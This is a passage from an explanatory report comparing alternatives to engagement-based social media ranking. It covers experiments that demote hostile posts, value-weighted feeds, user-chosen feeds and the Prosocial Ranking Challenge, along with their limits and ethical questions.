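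The 1,256 people who completed the study, recruited in July and August 2024, were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. For the first three days, everyone kept their normal feed. For the next seven, some participants had hostile posts moved down, while others had about 11 hostile posts a day added from the feeds of participants who shared their politics. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

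| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
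| Sadness, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The shifts of about 2 degrees were similar for both parties. Piccardi and colleagues equate them with about three years' change in American affective polarization. But the margins of error are wide, so the gain of 2.1 degrees could be anything from 0.15 to 4.1. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody checked whether the warmer feelings lasted beyond the next day.

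This result is compatible with the Facebook experiments of 2020, which found no effect on polarization. A shift of 2 degrees is only about 0.1 SD, slightly less than Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out. Piccardi's team also targeted hostile posts directly, while the Facebook researchers cut posts from a user's own side, whatever their tone. The six-month test by Stray and colleagues also found a shift of a degree or two, so a small effect of this kind looks real.

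The extension demoted posts severely, multiplying a post's position by ten and by the number of attitudes it expressed, then moving it down that many places. A post in fourth place with five of the attitudes fell 200 places, more than twice the 94 posts the typical participant looked at in a day. A platform that used a gentler penalty might get a smaller effect.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and concluded that any loss to the platform would be small. Their experiment had too few participants to establish this. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the comparison group, a 16% fall that would alarm any platform if it were real. The six-week experiment that hid toxic posts on three platforms did find that people spent less time on those platforms.

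A browser extension has limits that a platform would not. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), the team's guide to the method, explains that an extension can easily push posts down but can promote only those the platform has already selected, unless researchers find posts elsewhere. An extension also can't change whole networks at once, so experiments that use one don't capture any effect of the ranking on what people write.

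### Correcting false impressions of other people

William Brady and colleagues chose a different civic aim, giving users an accurate picture of what other people think. A feed full of furious partisans may convince users that everyone is furious, even if a small minority wrote most of the posts. The researchers used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds, so they could control the whole ranking instead of rearranging posts X had already chosen.

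In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, researchers gave 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election: one ranked by engagement, one chronological, and one that reduced the influence of extreme users. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement feed contained nearly 80% more moral outrage than the chronological one after the election. It also led people to think their network was more hostile to the other party.

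The redesigned feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and people judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts. They also enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. The improvement was modest. A summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, reports a 6–7% cut in group-related, moral and emotional content and no significant change in animosity. Bluesky's users lean left, so the same feed might work differently elsewhere.

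Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that people with the engagement feed thought others were *less* tolerant of toxic posts than they really were, which the researchers had not expected. Brady suggests that these people saw the angry replies and took them for general disapproval. (The university's release quotes him describing the opposite error, but it also calls the result unexpected, which fits only Kellogg's version.) If he is right, correcting the error means telling people that their network is more tolerant of toxic posts than they thought. Giving people a more accurate view of others may therefore conflict with making them more civil.

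By the university's account, the ranking Brady's team designed made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. It therefore ranked posts partly by their content, and some of the fall in toxicity follows directly from that. Brady told Kellogg that his team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out users' influence, which describes just part of the design.

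### Ranking by a whole set of values

Both projects chose one civic aim in advance. Alexandria, a system by Kolluri and colleagues (2025), instead lets users choose from 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness, and uses language models to rerank their feeds in real time, as Chan and colleagues describe. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that such a list does not record which values conflict, even though a ranking can promote some values only by giving others less weight.

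They instead used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges 19 values in a circle so that neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict. Caring, for instance, is opposite achievement. GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The software then adds up the weighted ratings, as an ordinary ranking formula would.

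Suppose a user sets the weights for caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1. A post thanking a nurse (caring 6, achievement 1) scores 6.5. A post about a friend's promotion (achievement 6) scores 3, and a tycoon's boast (achievement 4, power 6) scores −4. Achievement still raises a post's score, but the boast would need a much higher achievement rating to offset its display of power.

One weakness of the scoring is that a post gets 0 for caring both when it has nothing to do with caring and when it sneers at people who care, so this user's feed would treat the sneer the same as an unrelated post, such as a weather report. A post also gains from each favoured value it expresses, which gives moralising posts an advantage over jokes.

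In a test on 141 Americans' own X feeds, participants picked out the feed ranked by one of their important values 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 250 participants set the weights on the values themselves. Those who adjusted one value recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who adjusted more than one recognised it 62% of the time.

The best evidence of what people choose comes from 47 participants who could adjust all 19 values. Their settings tended to match the values they had reported in a questionnaire, though loosely (average correlation 0.39). Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in their ordinary feeds. The new feeds contained more posts expressing values of every kind, but values such as caring and equality gained about three and a half times as much prominence as wealth, power and achievement. Openness to change, the group that includes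 novelty and pleasure, gained more than tradition and security.

These choices may be more high-minded than what people want day to day, because participants had just answered 57 questions about their values and used the controls in a single session. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found that the new order had almost no correlation with X's, and took this as a sign that current rankings don't reflect what users want. But a random shuffle would also have had almost no correlation with X's order. The experiment tested whether people could recognise their feed, but not whether they would prefer to use it.

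### Is it manipulation?

Three quarters of participants in the X experiment noticed no effect on their use of the site, yet those whose feeds had changed felt differently about the other party. The participants had agreed to take part in research, but a platform that changed its feed in the same way would be influencing the political feelings of people who had agreed only to its terms of service.

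Users haven't agreed to the emotional effects of engagement ranking either. Adding 11 existing posts a day was enough to make people colder towards their opponents, and an engagement ranking determines how many such posts people see. The engineers of an engagement ranking may want only clicks, while the designers of a civic ranking set out to change feelings, but this difference matters less once a company knows the side effects, as with James, the cafeteria manager.

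The comparison shows only that the two are equally open to the charge of manipulation. Whether either is manipulative depends partly on whether it misleads people. If an engagement ranking shows far more hostility than people express, reducing the excess gives users a truer picture. Hiding nearly all hostility could make users feel warmer towards their opponents by concealing how those opponents talk. A platform with this worry should reduce hostility no lower than its rate in what people write, which Brady's team could measure on Bluesky.

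Hiding the ranking rule from users is harder to excuse. In Jia and colleagues' mock feeds, visible warnings made participants much more likely to feel that the platform threatened free speech or tried to manipulate them, and the warnings hardly worked on Republicans. Demoting posts without telling participants caused no such reaction, but this is weak evidence of consent because people can't object to something they don't notice. A platform could announce the rule and let users switch it off, and Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) presents the X method as a step towards such control. Neither experiment tested whether the benefit remains when people know about the ranking.

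Critics may also call such a ranking paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people for their own good. That criticism fits a ranking meant to make the user calmer, but it fits less well when the aim is to protect others from partisan hatred, much as a limit on factory smoke mainly protects people other than the factory's owner. Someone who enjoys political fights could still fairly complain that the platform is using their feed to improve other people's politics. Letting users turn the ranking off would address that complaint, but the people who most enjoy political fights would be the most likely to do so.

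### Are the values and the classifiers fair?

Nearly everyone in a democracy can accept a rule against promoting political violence. But the same list of eight attitudes also includes opposition to working with the other party, which can be a reasonable strategy for a party that thinks compromise has failed its voters.

The contested items may matter most. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that three kinds of post predicted colder feelings by the end of the study: those that expressed dislike of the other party, those that opposed cooperation, and those that treated facts in a biased way. Posts supporting violence did not. A platform that demoted only what almost everyone condemns might therefore lose much of the effect. One that also demoted contested posts could argue that engagement ranking already favours some contested values over others, without disclosing this,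 and that a written list at least gives critics something to challenge. That argument doesn't settle who should have the authority to write the list.

Even when people agree on a value, the classifier may apply it unevenly. On X, it flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. X may have been showing Republicans more hostile posts, or the model may have flagged conservative language more readily. The model's agreement with human raters doesn't settle which, because the raters were two members of the research team. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own system, since language models tend to reflect Western values.

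This bias can at least be measured. A platform could ask Democrats and Republicans to rate the same posts, then publish how often the classifier wrongly flags posts from each side. It could do the same for dialects and minority groups. Click predictions can be biased too, but there is no definition of what deserves a click to check them against.

### Would it silence justified anger?

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice and that protest is essential to politics, but their rules don't always allow for this. Their rule for undemocratic practices gives a post 2 out of 3 if it contains name-calling, emotion or exaggeration, even if it supports no such practice. Only a post that combines all of these with support for an undemocratic practice gets a 3. The rule gives no rating for a calm, polite proposal to ignore an election result, so an angry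 post about police violence could score worse than that proposal.

Ranking rules would work better if they separated what a post advocates from how angry it sounds, and anger at an official's conduct from contempt for everyone who voted the other way. The X experiment already required a post to show four of the eight attitudes before demoting it, so anger alone should not have triggered a demotion. Jia and colleagues propose balancing several values instead of maximising one. Under such a formula, a post about an injustice could lose points for hostility and regain them for informing people.

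Even a well-written rule will disadvantage some groups more than others, because people with more to protest about will write more angry posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which members of minorities reported that platforms had mistaken their posts about racism for hate speech. Limiting the most active accounts, as Brady's feed did, avoids some judgments about tone but may also limit campaign organisers, who often post a lot.

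Engagement ranking does not reliably help protesters, because it promotes their opponents' abuse along with their own appeals. That is a reason to replace it, but not with a rule that hides nine in ten of the posts a model classifies as hostile. Before launching a civic ranking, a platform could run the classifier on posts from past protest movements that most people now consider justified, and count how many would have been hidden.

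## Should each user choose the objective?

A platform that builds civic values into its ranking has to choose them for everyone. If every ranking favours something, the platform could instead let each user choose what their own feed favours. It could then satisfy both someone who wants calm and someone who wants arguments. Choice would also weaken the charge of manipulation, because a person who has picked a ranking knows about it and has agreed to it.

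A parent writing for The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, describes pressing "Don't recommend channel" on objectionable videos to try to retrain YouTube for a chess-playing son. The parent would much rather pick a recommendation system from a menu. The options could range from "hate-free" to "full-on hate", or be brands such as "GothamChess's picks", after a popular chess channel.

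### From buttons to rival rankings

Platforms today mostly offer choice through buttons and settings. Meta's own list of these controls from March 2026, *User Control*, has about twenty entries, including "Interested" and "Not interested" buttons, a list of words to avoid, a 30-day pause on suggested posts and a switch for political recommendations. The word list and the pause are filters, which remove suggested posts whatever their score.

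The buttons are less direct, because the company decides how much a user's stated preference counts. They began as "Show more" and "Show less", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed* quotes the company as saying that pressing one would "temporarily" raise or lower a post's ranking score. People press these buttons far less often than they like posts, so Meta trained a model to predict preferences from those few presses and added the predictions to a system that already used thousands of signals (Meta, 2022).

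Users can express more in plain language than by pressing a button. A language model can turn an instruction such as "more hiking, less celebrity news" into topics or scoring rules. At a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, industry staff thought this might suit people whose wants are too varied for fixed settings, but they doubted that users who rarely press a button would write instructions.

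Bluesky goes further and lets outsiders supply the feed. The feed's builder chooses the posts and their order, and users open it inside the ordinary app. The third-party tools SkyFeed and Graze help people build feeds from keywords, accounts and filters.

Middleware, third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's posts for users who choose it, would bring this arrangement to the large platforms. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and others at Stanford have promoted it since 2020. Supporters see it as a remedy for weak competition, because people could change the ranking without leaving their friends behind. A newspaper, a church or a chess channel could compete to rank posts without building a social network. The platform would have to open its posts to these rivals, which it has little commercial reason to do.

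### What Instagram and Facebook let people change

Over the past year, Meta has moved towards letting users control their feeds in plain language. Instagram began testing a panel called "Your Algorithm" in October 2025 for Reels, its short videos. By December every American user had it and could add or remove interests and see sample videos for each, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. The panel reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, according to *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026). Instagram creates the initial list of interests from the user's activity, and the user then corrects it.

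Facebook has a similar panel, and in October 2026 it added a chatbot that takes requests in the user's own words. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that the control covers the main feed and Reels and takes effect immediately. Facebook may also ask people who press "Interested" or "Not interested" what they liked or disliked about the post.

These controls let people change the subjects they see, which helps when a feed keeps showing them something they were only briefly curious about, but they don't let people choose the objective. Suppose a user asks for more gardening and the software adds 0.5 to the score of every gardening post. A guide to pruning rises from 0.3 to 0.8, and an angry argument about artificial grass rises from 0.6 to 1.1. The argument still ranks first because the request didn't change the weight on comments. The user could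 ask for fewer arguments, but Meta presents the chatbot as a way to see more or less of something, not as a way to stop the ranking from rewarding engagement.

An interest that a user adds through Meta's Your Algorithm controls gets extra weight only for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). After that, if someone asked for gardening but keeps watching celebrity gossip, their feed will presumably go back to showing gossip.

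### Building a feed from a stated intention

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, tested a system that gives users much more to decide. Bonsai builds a Bluesky feed from the user's description of it, in four steps:

1. The user describes the feed in ordinary words, and a language model suggests sources and kinds of post to include or limit.
2. The user edits the sources, which can be accounts, hashtags, searches or other people's feeds.
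3. The user marks each kind of post as strongly preferred, preferred, to show less often or never to show. The model GPT-4o scores every collected post from 0 to 10 against these wishes, and the software drops the zeros.
4. The user chooses how to balance relevance, recency and popularity, and the software combines the three orders into one.

Bonsai measures popularity as likes, plus three times reposts, plus twice replies. A user who picks the "Trending" setting therefore deliberately puts an engagement formula back into the feed.

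Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Fifteen of the feeds had instructions to exclude something, such as outrage-farming or, for one British participant, any mention of the United States. Seven raters checked posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' instructions. They judged that 70% of the posts were relevant and that Bonsai should have excluded 7%.

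Some participants felt freer because the feed no longer treated their behaviour as a request for content. They could like a friend's post without getting more of the same, or follow a colleague out of politeness without having to read everything the colleague wrote. Others struggled to say what they wanted. One tried to describe a sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do".

Four people kept refining their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile. Five made only a few edits. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either stopped using it or started a new one. One of them had asked for posts from people nearby, but Bonsai had no location data. The participants were interested enough in feeds to volunteer for a study about them, so most people would probably put in less work.

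### Few people touch the controls

Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. Low use is partly due to design, since one platform found that making controls easier to find or prompting people to use them could raise participation as much as tenfold.

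According to an internal Meta document from 2021, which a Massachusetts lawsuit made public, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, then whichever default they were given, about 0.7% of people would hide the counts and 65% would show them. The remaining 34% would keep whichever default Meta gave them. So a majority overrode a default they disliked, which is more encouraging for supporters of choice than the 0.72% figure alone.

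But a change in ranking is much harder to spot than a missing like count, as the reranking experiment on X showed. Users also can't tell what another ranking would be like until they have used it for a while, and they may take the default as the company's advice. Meta's internal research in 2022 found that young users rarely changed their settings and that some found the notification settings overwhelming. A longer list of options could make that worse. Most people will therefore have whatever objective the platform sets by default.

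### Steering by refusing

People who never open a settings page still influence their feeds by what they watch and skip. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how hard it is to steer a feed this way. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has a reflective system and an impulsive one. The reflective system determines whether the user opens an item, and the impulsive system determines how long they stay. The software is designed to maximise the time the user spends, and it learns from what they open.

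Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose calm music is worth 5 to her and keeps her listening for 5 minutes, while the singer is worth 4 and keeps her listening for 10. If she accepts the singer every time, the software gets more listening time by recommending the singer. It gets more from calm music only if she accepts the singer less than half the time.

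Refusing costs her something now and pays off later. Suppose one refusal is enough to convince the software. If she refuses the first recommendation, she gets nothing from it and 5 from each one after that, or 5(*n* − 1) over *n* recommendations. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 4*n*. Refusing is better only when *n* is more than 5. In general, she must look ahead by more than

value of preferred item / (value of preferred item − value of tempting item)

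recommendations. Shirali calls this minimum the burden of alignment. A user who looks less far ahead keeps accepting the tempting item, and the software has in effect trained her to serve its objective.

A "not interested" button lowers the burden, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Only people who don't want the item would bother to press the button, so a press identifies them. They can then keep opening nearly half of the tempting items without misleading the software. The table keeps the preferred item's value at 5 and the viewing times unchanged, and assumes that each press subtracts 0.2 from the user's payoff.

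| Value of the tempting item | Recommendations she must look ahead, by refusing only | With a button |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 5.9 |

Steering is hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the preferred one, though the user also loses least by giving up then. How much steering she has to do also depends on other users. If enough of them share her taste, the software may recommend calm music without her refusing anything. If most of them want the singer, it recommends the singer by default, and her choices have to show that she wants something else. People with unusual tastes therefore have to do the steering, and those who act on impulse are the least able to do it.

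Shirali's model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the software correctly infers their strategy, and it has not been tested on real people. Actual buttons may help less than the one in the table. Two of Bonsai's testers complained that telling Twitter or Bluesky to show less of something had made no difference, and if the effect of a press wears off, the user has to press the button again. When Facebook announced new feed controls, Axios' *Facebook plans to give users more controls over what they see* (2021) summed up the company's message to users as "You decide!" If the feed is ranked by engagement, such controls also leave users to correct the ranking themselves.

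### Choices that affect other people

A user who picks "full-on hate" from the menu may be content, but the people under attack had no say. Controls that users must switch on do little to reduce this kind of harm. Suppose a platform offers the ranking that cut hostile posts by 91% in the X experiment, and 3% of users switch it on. Views of hostile posts across the platform would fall by less than 3%, and by even less if those users already saw little hostility. If the platform made the ranking the default and 35% of users kept it, as happened with hidden like counts, views would fall by about 32%. People who post would also have some reason to write differently if a third of their audience used the ranking, but almost none if only 3% did.

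A platform that lets users choose the objective still needs rules against threats and abuse that apply to everyone, whatever their settings. Beyond those rules, there is a case for free choice, because people may reasonably read things their neighbours dislike.

People can misuse feed controls in ways that hurt others. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported or dismissed posts to help their own account or a cause. This works only if the platform lets one person's reports and dismissals affect other people's feeds. Some platforms limit the effect by capping these signals, and some have explored trust scores for the users who send them. A platform could apply each signal only to the sender's own feed, but it would then lose the kind of data that Facebook's model of dislike was trained on.

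### Would people choose one-sided feeds?

One of Bonsai's testers asked for neutral sources, allowed "a bit of liberal bias" and ruled out conservative outlets. Another accepted that ordinary feeds also create echo chambers, but said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules".

That discomfort may be useful, because writing the rule down makes people examine a preference for their own side that they could otherwise click on without thinking. When Facebook users chose their own news sources in Braghieri and colleagues' experiment, their sources became less partisan. But the Twitter feeds rebuilt from users' answers had fewer posts from the other side, so the result probably depends on what people are choosing between.

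It's also unclear how much harm a one-sided feed does. Nyhan and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they made feeds more mixed for three months, but that is weak evidence about the effect of spending years in a feed with no opponents. A builder could show users how one-sided their sources are and leave the decision to them.

### Privacy and the cost of outside ranking

Bluesky's posts are public, so anyone may read and rank them, but many Facebook posts are for friends only. A user can agree to let a middleware company read their own posts, but the friends whose posts fill the feed have not agreed to share theirs. The Facebook quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal was installed by about 270,000 people and collected data on up to 87 million, most of them friends of those who had installed it. A good personal ranking would also need records of what the user reads and for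 how long. Even a written request can reveal something private, such as a request not to see posts about pregnancy.

The middleware company could instead send its ranking formula to the platform, which would run it without sharing any posts outside the platform. Users would then have to trust the platform to run a rival's formula faithfully. Software on the user's own phone could avoid both problems, if the phone can handle the computation.

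That work is expensive when a language model reads every post. El Malki and colleagues name cost and delay among the reasons large platforms have not widely adopted such models for ranking. If a personal feed takes in 1,000 new posts a day and scoring each one costs a fiftieth of a cent, the total is 20 cents a day, or $6 a month. That is more than the $4.50 the platform in the earlier advertising example earned from its user. If 10,000 people share a feed, the model scores each post only once, and the cost per person is almost nothing. Outside ranking will therefore be cheapest as a menu of ready-made feeds, like the one the parent wanted, and most expensive when it follows each person's own instructions.

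Someone would still have to pay for middleware. A subscription would exclude people who can't afford it, and a middleware company funded by advertising would have the same reason as the platform to keep users scrolling. The market could survive with a small share of users, since 3% of a platform with 200 million users is 6 million customers. The other 194 million would still have the platform's default.

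## How do the alternatives compare when tested side by side?

If most people keep the feed the platform gives them, the choice of default ranking matters a great deal. Separate tests of each alternative are a poor guide to that choice because they took place on different platforms in different years and measured different things. One ranking may look better than another only because its test was easier.

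The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the largest attempt to compare several alternatives under the same conditions. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of five new rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. A browser extension applied each new ranking across Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the presidential election.

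The extension sent roughly the first 50 posts of each feed through the researchers' server, much as in the earlier reranking experiment on X. The control group's feeds also went through the server, with the same delay, so a slower feed can't explain any difference between the groups.

### The five rankings

The researchers chose two of the rankings, which use classifiers built by Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped pay for that part of the test. Judges picked the other three from a public competition.

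- *Uprank Bridging* reorders posts and comments by their average score on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* uses the same six qualities but takes points off for insults, threats, scaremongering, stereotyping, moral outrage and the like.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that go against expectations about either party, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California.
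- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts on political and social issues with others that a language model rates at least 3 out of 5 for both the average Republican and the average Democrat.
- *Add News* inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets, on subjects like those the user already sees, until they make up as much as 15% of the feed. Half come from moderate outlets and a quarter from each political side.

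The formula for the second ranking is:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Each term is an average between 0 and 1, and "persuasion" covers tactics such as scaremongering and scapegoating. Suppose a passionate comment scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, while a milder one scores 0.3, 0.1 and 0. *Uprank Bridging* ranks the passionate comment first because its bridging score is higher. When the formula also subtracts the bad qualities, the milder comment ranks first, with 0.25 against 0.

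Despite their names, these two rankings score a post's wording rather than whether opposing groups approve of it. That makes them closer to a ranking with civic values written in. Only *Diverse Approval* scores posts on approval from both sides, and the researchers did not systematically check its model's predictions about each party.

### Results for all five together

Stray and colleagues committed in advance to judging the five rankings by their combined result. Together, the rankings lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.05 SD.

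The index combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, a change just short of statistical significance. Only about half of the change in the index came from people feeling warmer towards the other party. The rest came from people feeling cooler towards their own, which a platform might not want to count as a success.

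Participants' trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for political opponents or support for partisan violence.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD. The survey asked whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

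Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.2 on Reddit (11%), but rose by 0.32 on X (11%). These small changes in minutes are sizeable percentages because participants averaged only a few minutes a day on each site. Total time across the three fell by about 2%, which could be due to chance.

The researchers can't explain the rise on X. It suggests that a platform's own ranking doesn't always keep people there longest, so a better feed need not reduce the time they spend on the platform. But the extension recorded only activity on computers, and some of the extra time may have replaced time on phones.

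### Did any ranking stand out?

The table gives the results for each ranking, with effects unlikely to be due to chance in bold.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
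| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Polarization fell most with *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, but the experiment can't show that these two work better than the others. With five rankings to test, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one will look effective by luck even if none is. The usual correction requires a result that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and neither ranking met that standard.

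The results also don't show that the other three failed. Stray and colleagues had planned for about 1,500 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. Comparing each person's answers before and after let the test detect smaller effects, but it would still miss a true effect of 0.02 SD about four times in five.

*Diverse Approval* had a disappointing result for supporters of bridging. It had the smallest estimated effect on polarization and cut time on X by about a sixth, though its true effect on polarization could be as large as that of *Add News*.

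*Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline in people's experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often depressing, that people dislike having their expectations contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones users valued. The last explanation looks weak, because *Add News* removed nothing, and *Diverse Approval* also replaced political posts without measurably worsening people's experience. *Add News* also failed at its original purpose, since people who saw more news were no better at telling real headlines from false ones.

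*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had the fewest drawbacks of the five. It reduced polarization without clearly worsening people's experience, and total time on the three platforms hardly changed. It also needs no outside posts, so a platform could add it to an existing ranking fairly easily.

### Who took part, and for how long

More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the final survey. The team's public record of its plans, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), had allowed for as many as 12,000. People dropped out of every group at about the same rate, so the comparison between groups should be fair. But people willing to run researchers' software for months may react differently from everyone else.

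The final survey took place in January, about four months after the first two rankings started. Technical problems had delayed the other three, which had been running for about three months. The polarization results therefore come from three or four months of use, even though the whole experiment lasted six.

The extension worked only in the Chrome browser on a computer. Participants still had ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably diluted the effects.

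About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. This matters little for the main result, because polarization fell by about the same amount among Democrats (0.026 SD) as among other participants (0.032 SD). It may matter more for engagement, because total time barely changed among Democrats but fell by 0.69 minutes a day among the others. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, total time in a sample with equal numbers of each would have fallen by about 0.33 minutes a day, or 4% instead of 2%, which would make the rankings less attractive to a platform.

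### Is so small an effect worth having?

For one person, a change of 0.027 SD is negligible, enough to move someone in the middle of the population past about 1% of the others. Across a whole platform, it could matter. Suppose 10% of a platform's 200 million users are so hostile to the other party that they would refuse to have a friend from it. If feelings toward the other party followed a bell curve and everyone's warmed by 0.027 SD, that share would fall to about 9.5%, or nearly a million fewer people.

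It is less clear whether this would improve politics. Support for violence did not change in the experiment, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers see little connection between affective polarization and support for undemocratic behaviour. Even if a million people gave friendlier survey answers, they might not behave differently.

One-off exercises, such as watching an advert or talking to an opponent, have a larger effect than a new ranking, narrowing the thermometer gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect wears off. A ranking can keep working for as long as a platform uses it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own announcement, goes further and calls the effects of such a change permanent and "potentially compounding". The experiment doesn't support that, because the last survey took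 place while people still had the new feeds, so nobody knows how long the effect would last once the feeds were removed, and the team has not reported whether it grew from one survey to the next.

A platform that adopted one of these rankings for everyone might get a larger effect, partly because the ranking would also cover phones. If participants saw half their posts on a phone, and the effect is proportional to the share of posts a ranking controls, full coverage would double it to about 0.05 SD. The team also expects people who write posts and other users to adapt to the ranking. Earlier research offers some support for this, but this experiment could not measure how much the adaptation would add. Some of the team are now building open ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, which would at least bring such feeds to phones.

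### Which feeds leave people better informed?

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, measured both agreement and accuracy, because people can agree with each other and still be wrong. About 500 Americans voted for, voted against or passed on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

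Another 1,000 people rated their own belief on each topic from 0 to 100, read three of the posts about it, and rated their belief again. The researchers chose the three posts in one of five ways:

- at random;
- the most votes of any kind, for or against;
- the most votes in favour from the reader's own political side, which is the closest to an ordinary personalised feed;
- the most even support from liberals and conservatives, a simple form of bridging;
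- the most support from the reader's opponents combined with the most passes from the reader's own side, which shows people arguments their own side tends to overlook. This is a form of "intelligence-based" ranking, the researchers' term for promoting posts likely to make a group's collective judgment more accurate.

Readers of the personalised feed ended up further apart on the matters of opinion and less accurate about the forecasts than readers of any other feed, but they rated its posts the most insightful. A platform that ranked posts by how insightful users said they were would have chosen the feed that left users least accurate.

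Neither alternative was a clear winner. To compare two feeds, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 readers from each and counted how often one group did better. Bridging produced more agreement than the personalised feed in 65% of these comparisons, but more than random posts in only 35%. Intelligence-based ranking produced a more accurate average forecast than random posts in 67% of comparisons and than the personalised feed in 60%, but it beat the posts with the most votes of any kind in only 17%. The summary in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* omits this last result and reports that intelligence-based ranking beat "engagement-based ranking".

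Readers found the posts with the most votes to be the least civil and most emotional. If that result holds up, a ranking that demotes heated posts could remove some useful arguments along with the insults.

This result may not hold up, because each feed had only about 200 readers, and drawing thousands of groups from the same 200 people adds no new information about anyone else. The experiment also used only three forecasts. Two of the three predicted events did not happen, so a feed that just made readers more doubtful would have looked accurate. The experiment appeared again at a computing conference in 2026. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) stresses that the effects varied widely by topic.

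### Simulating a whole network

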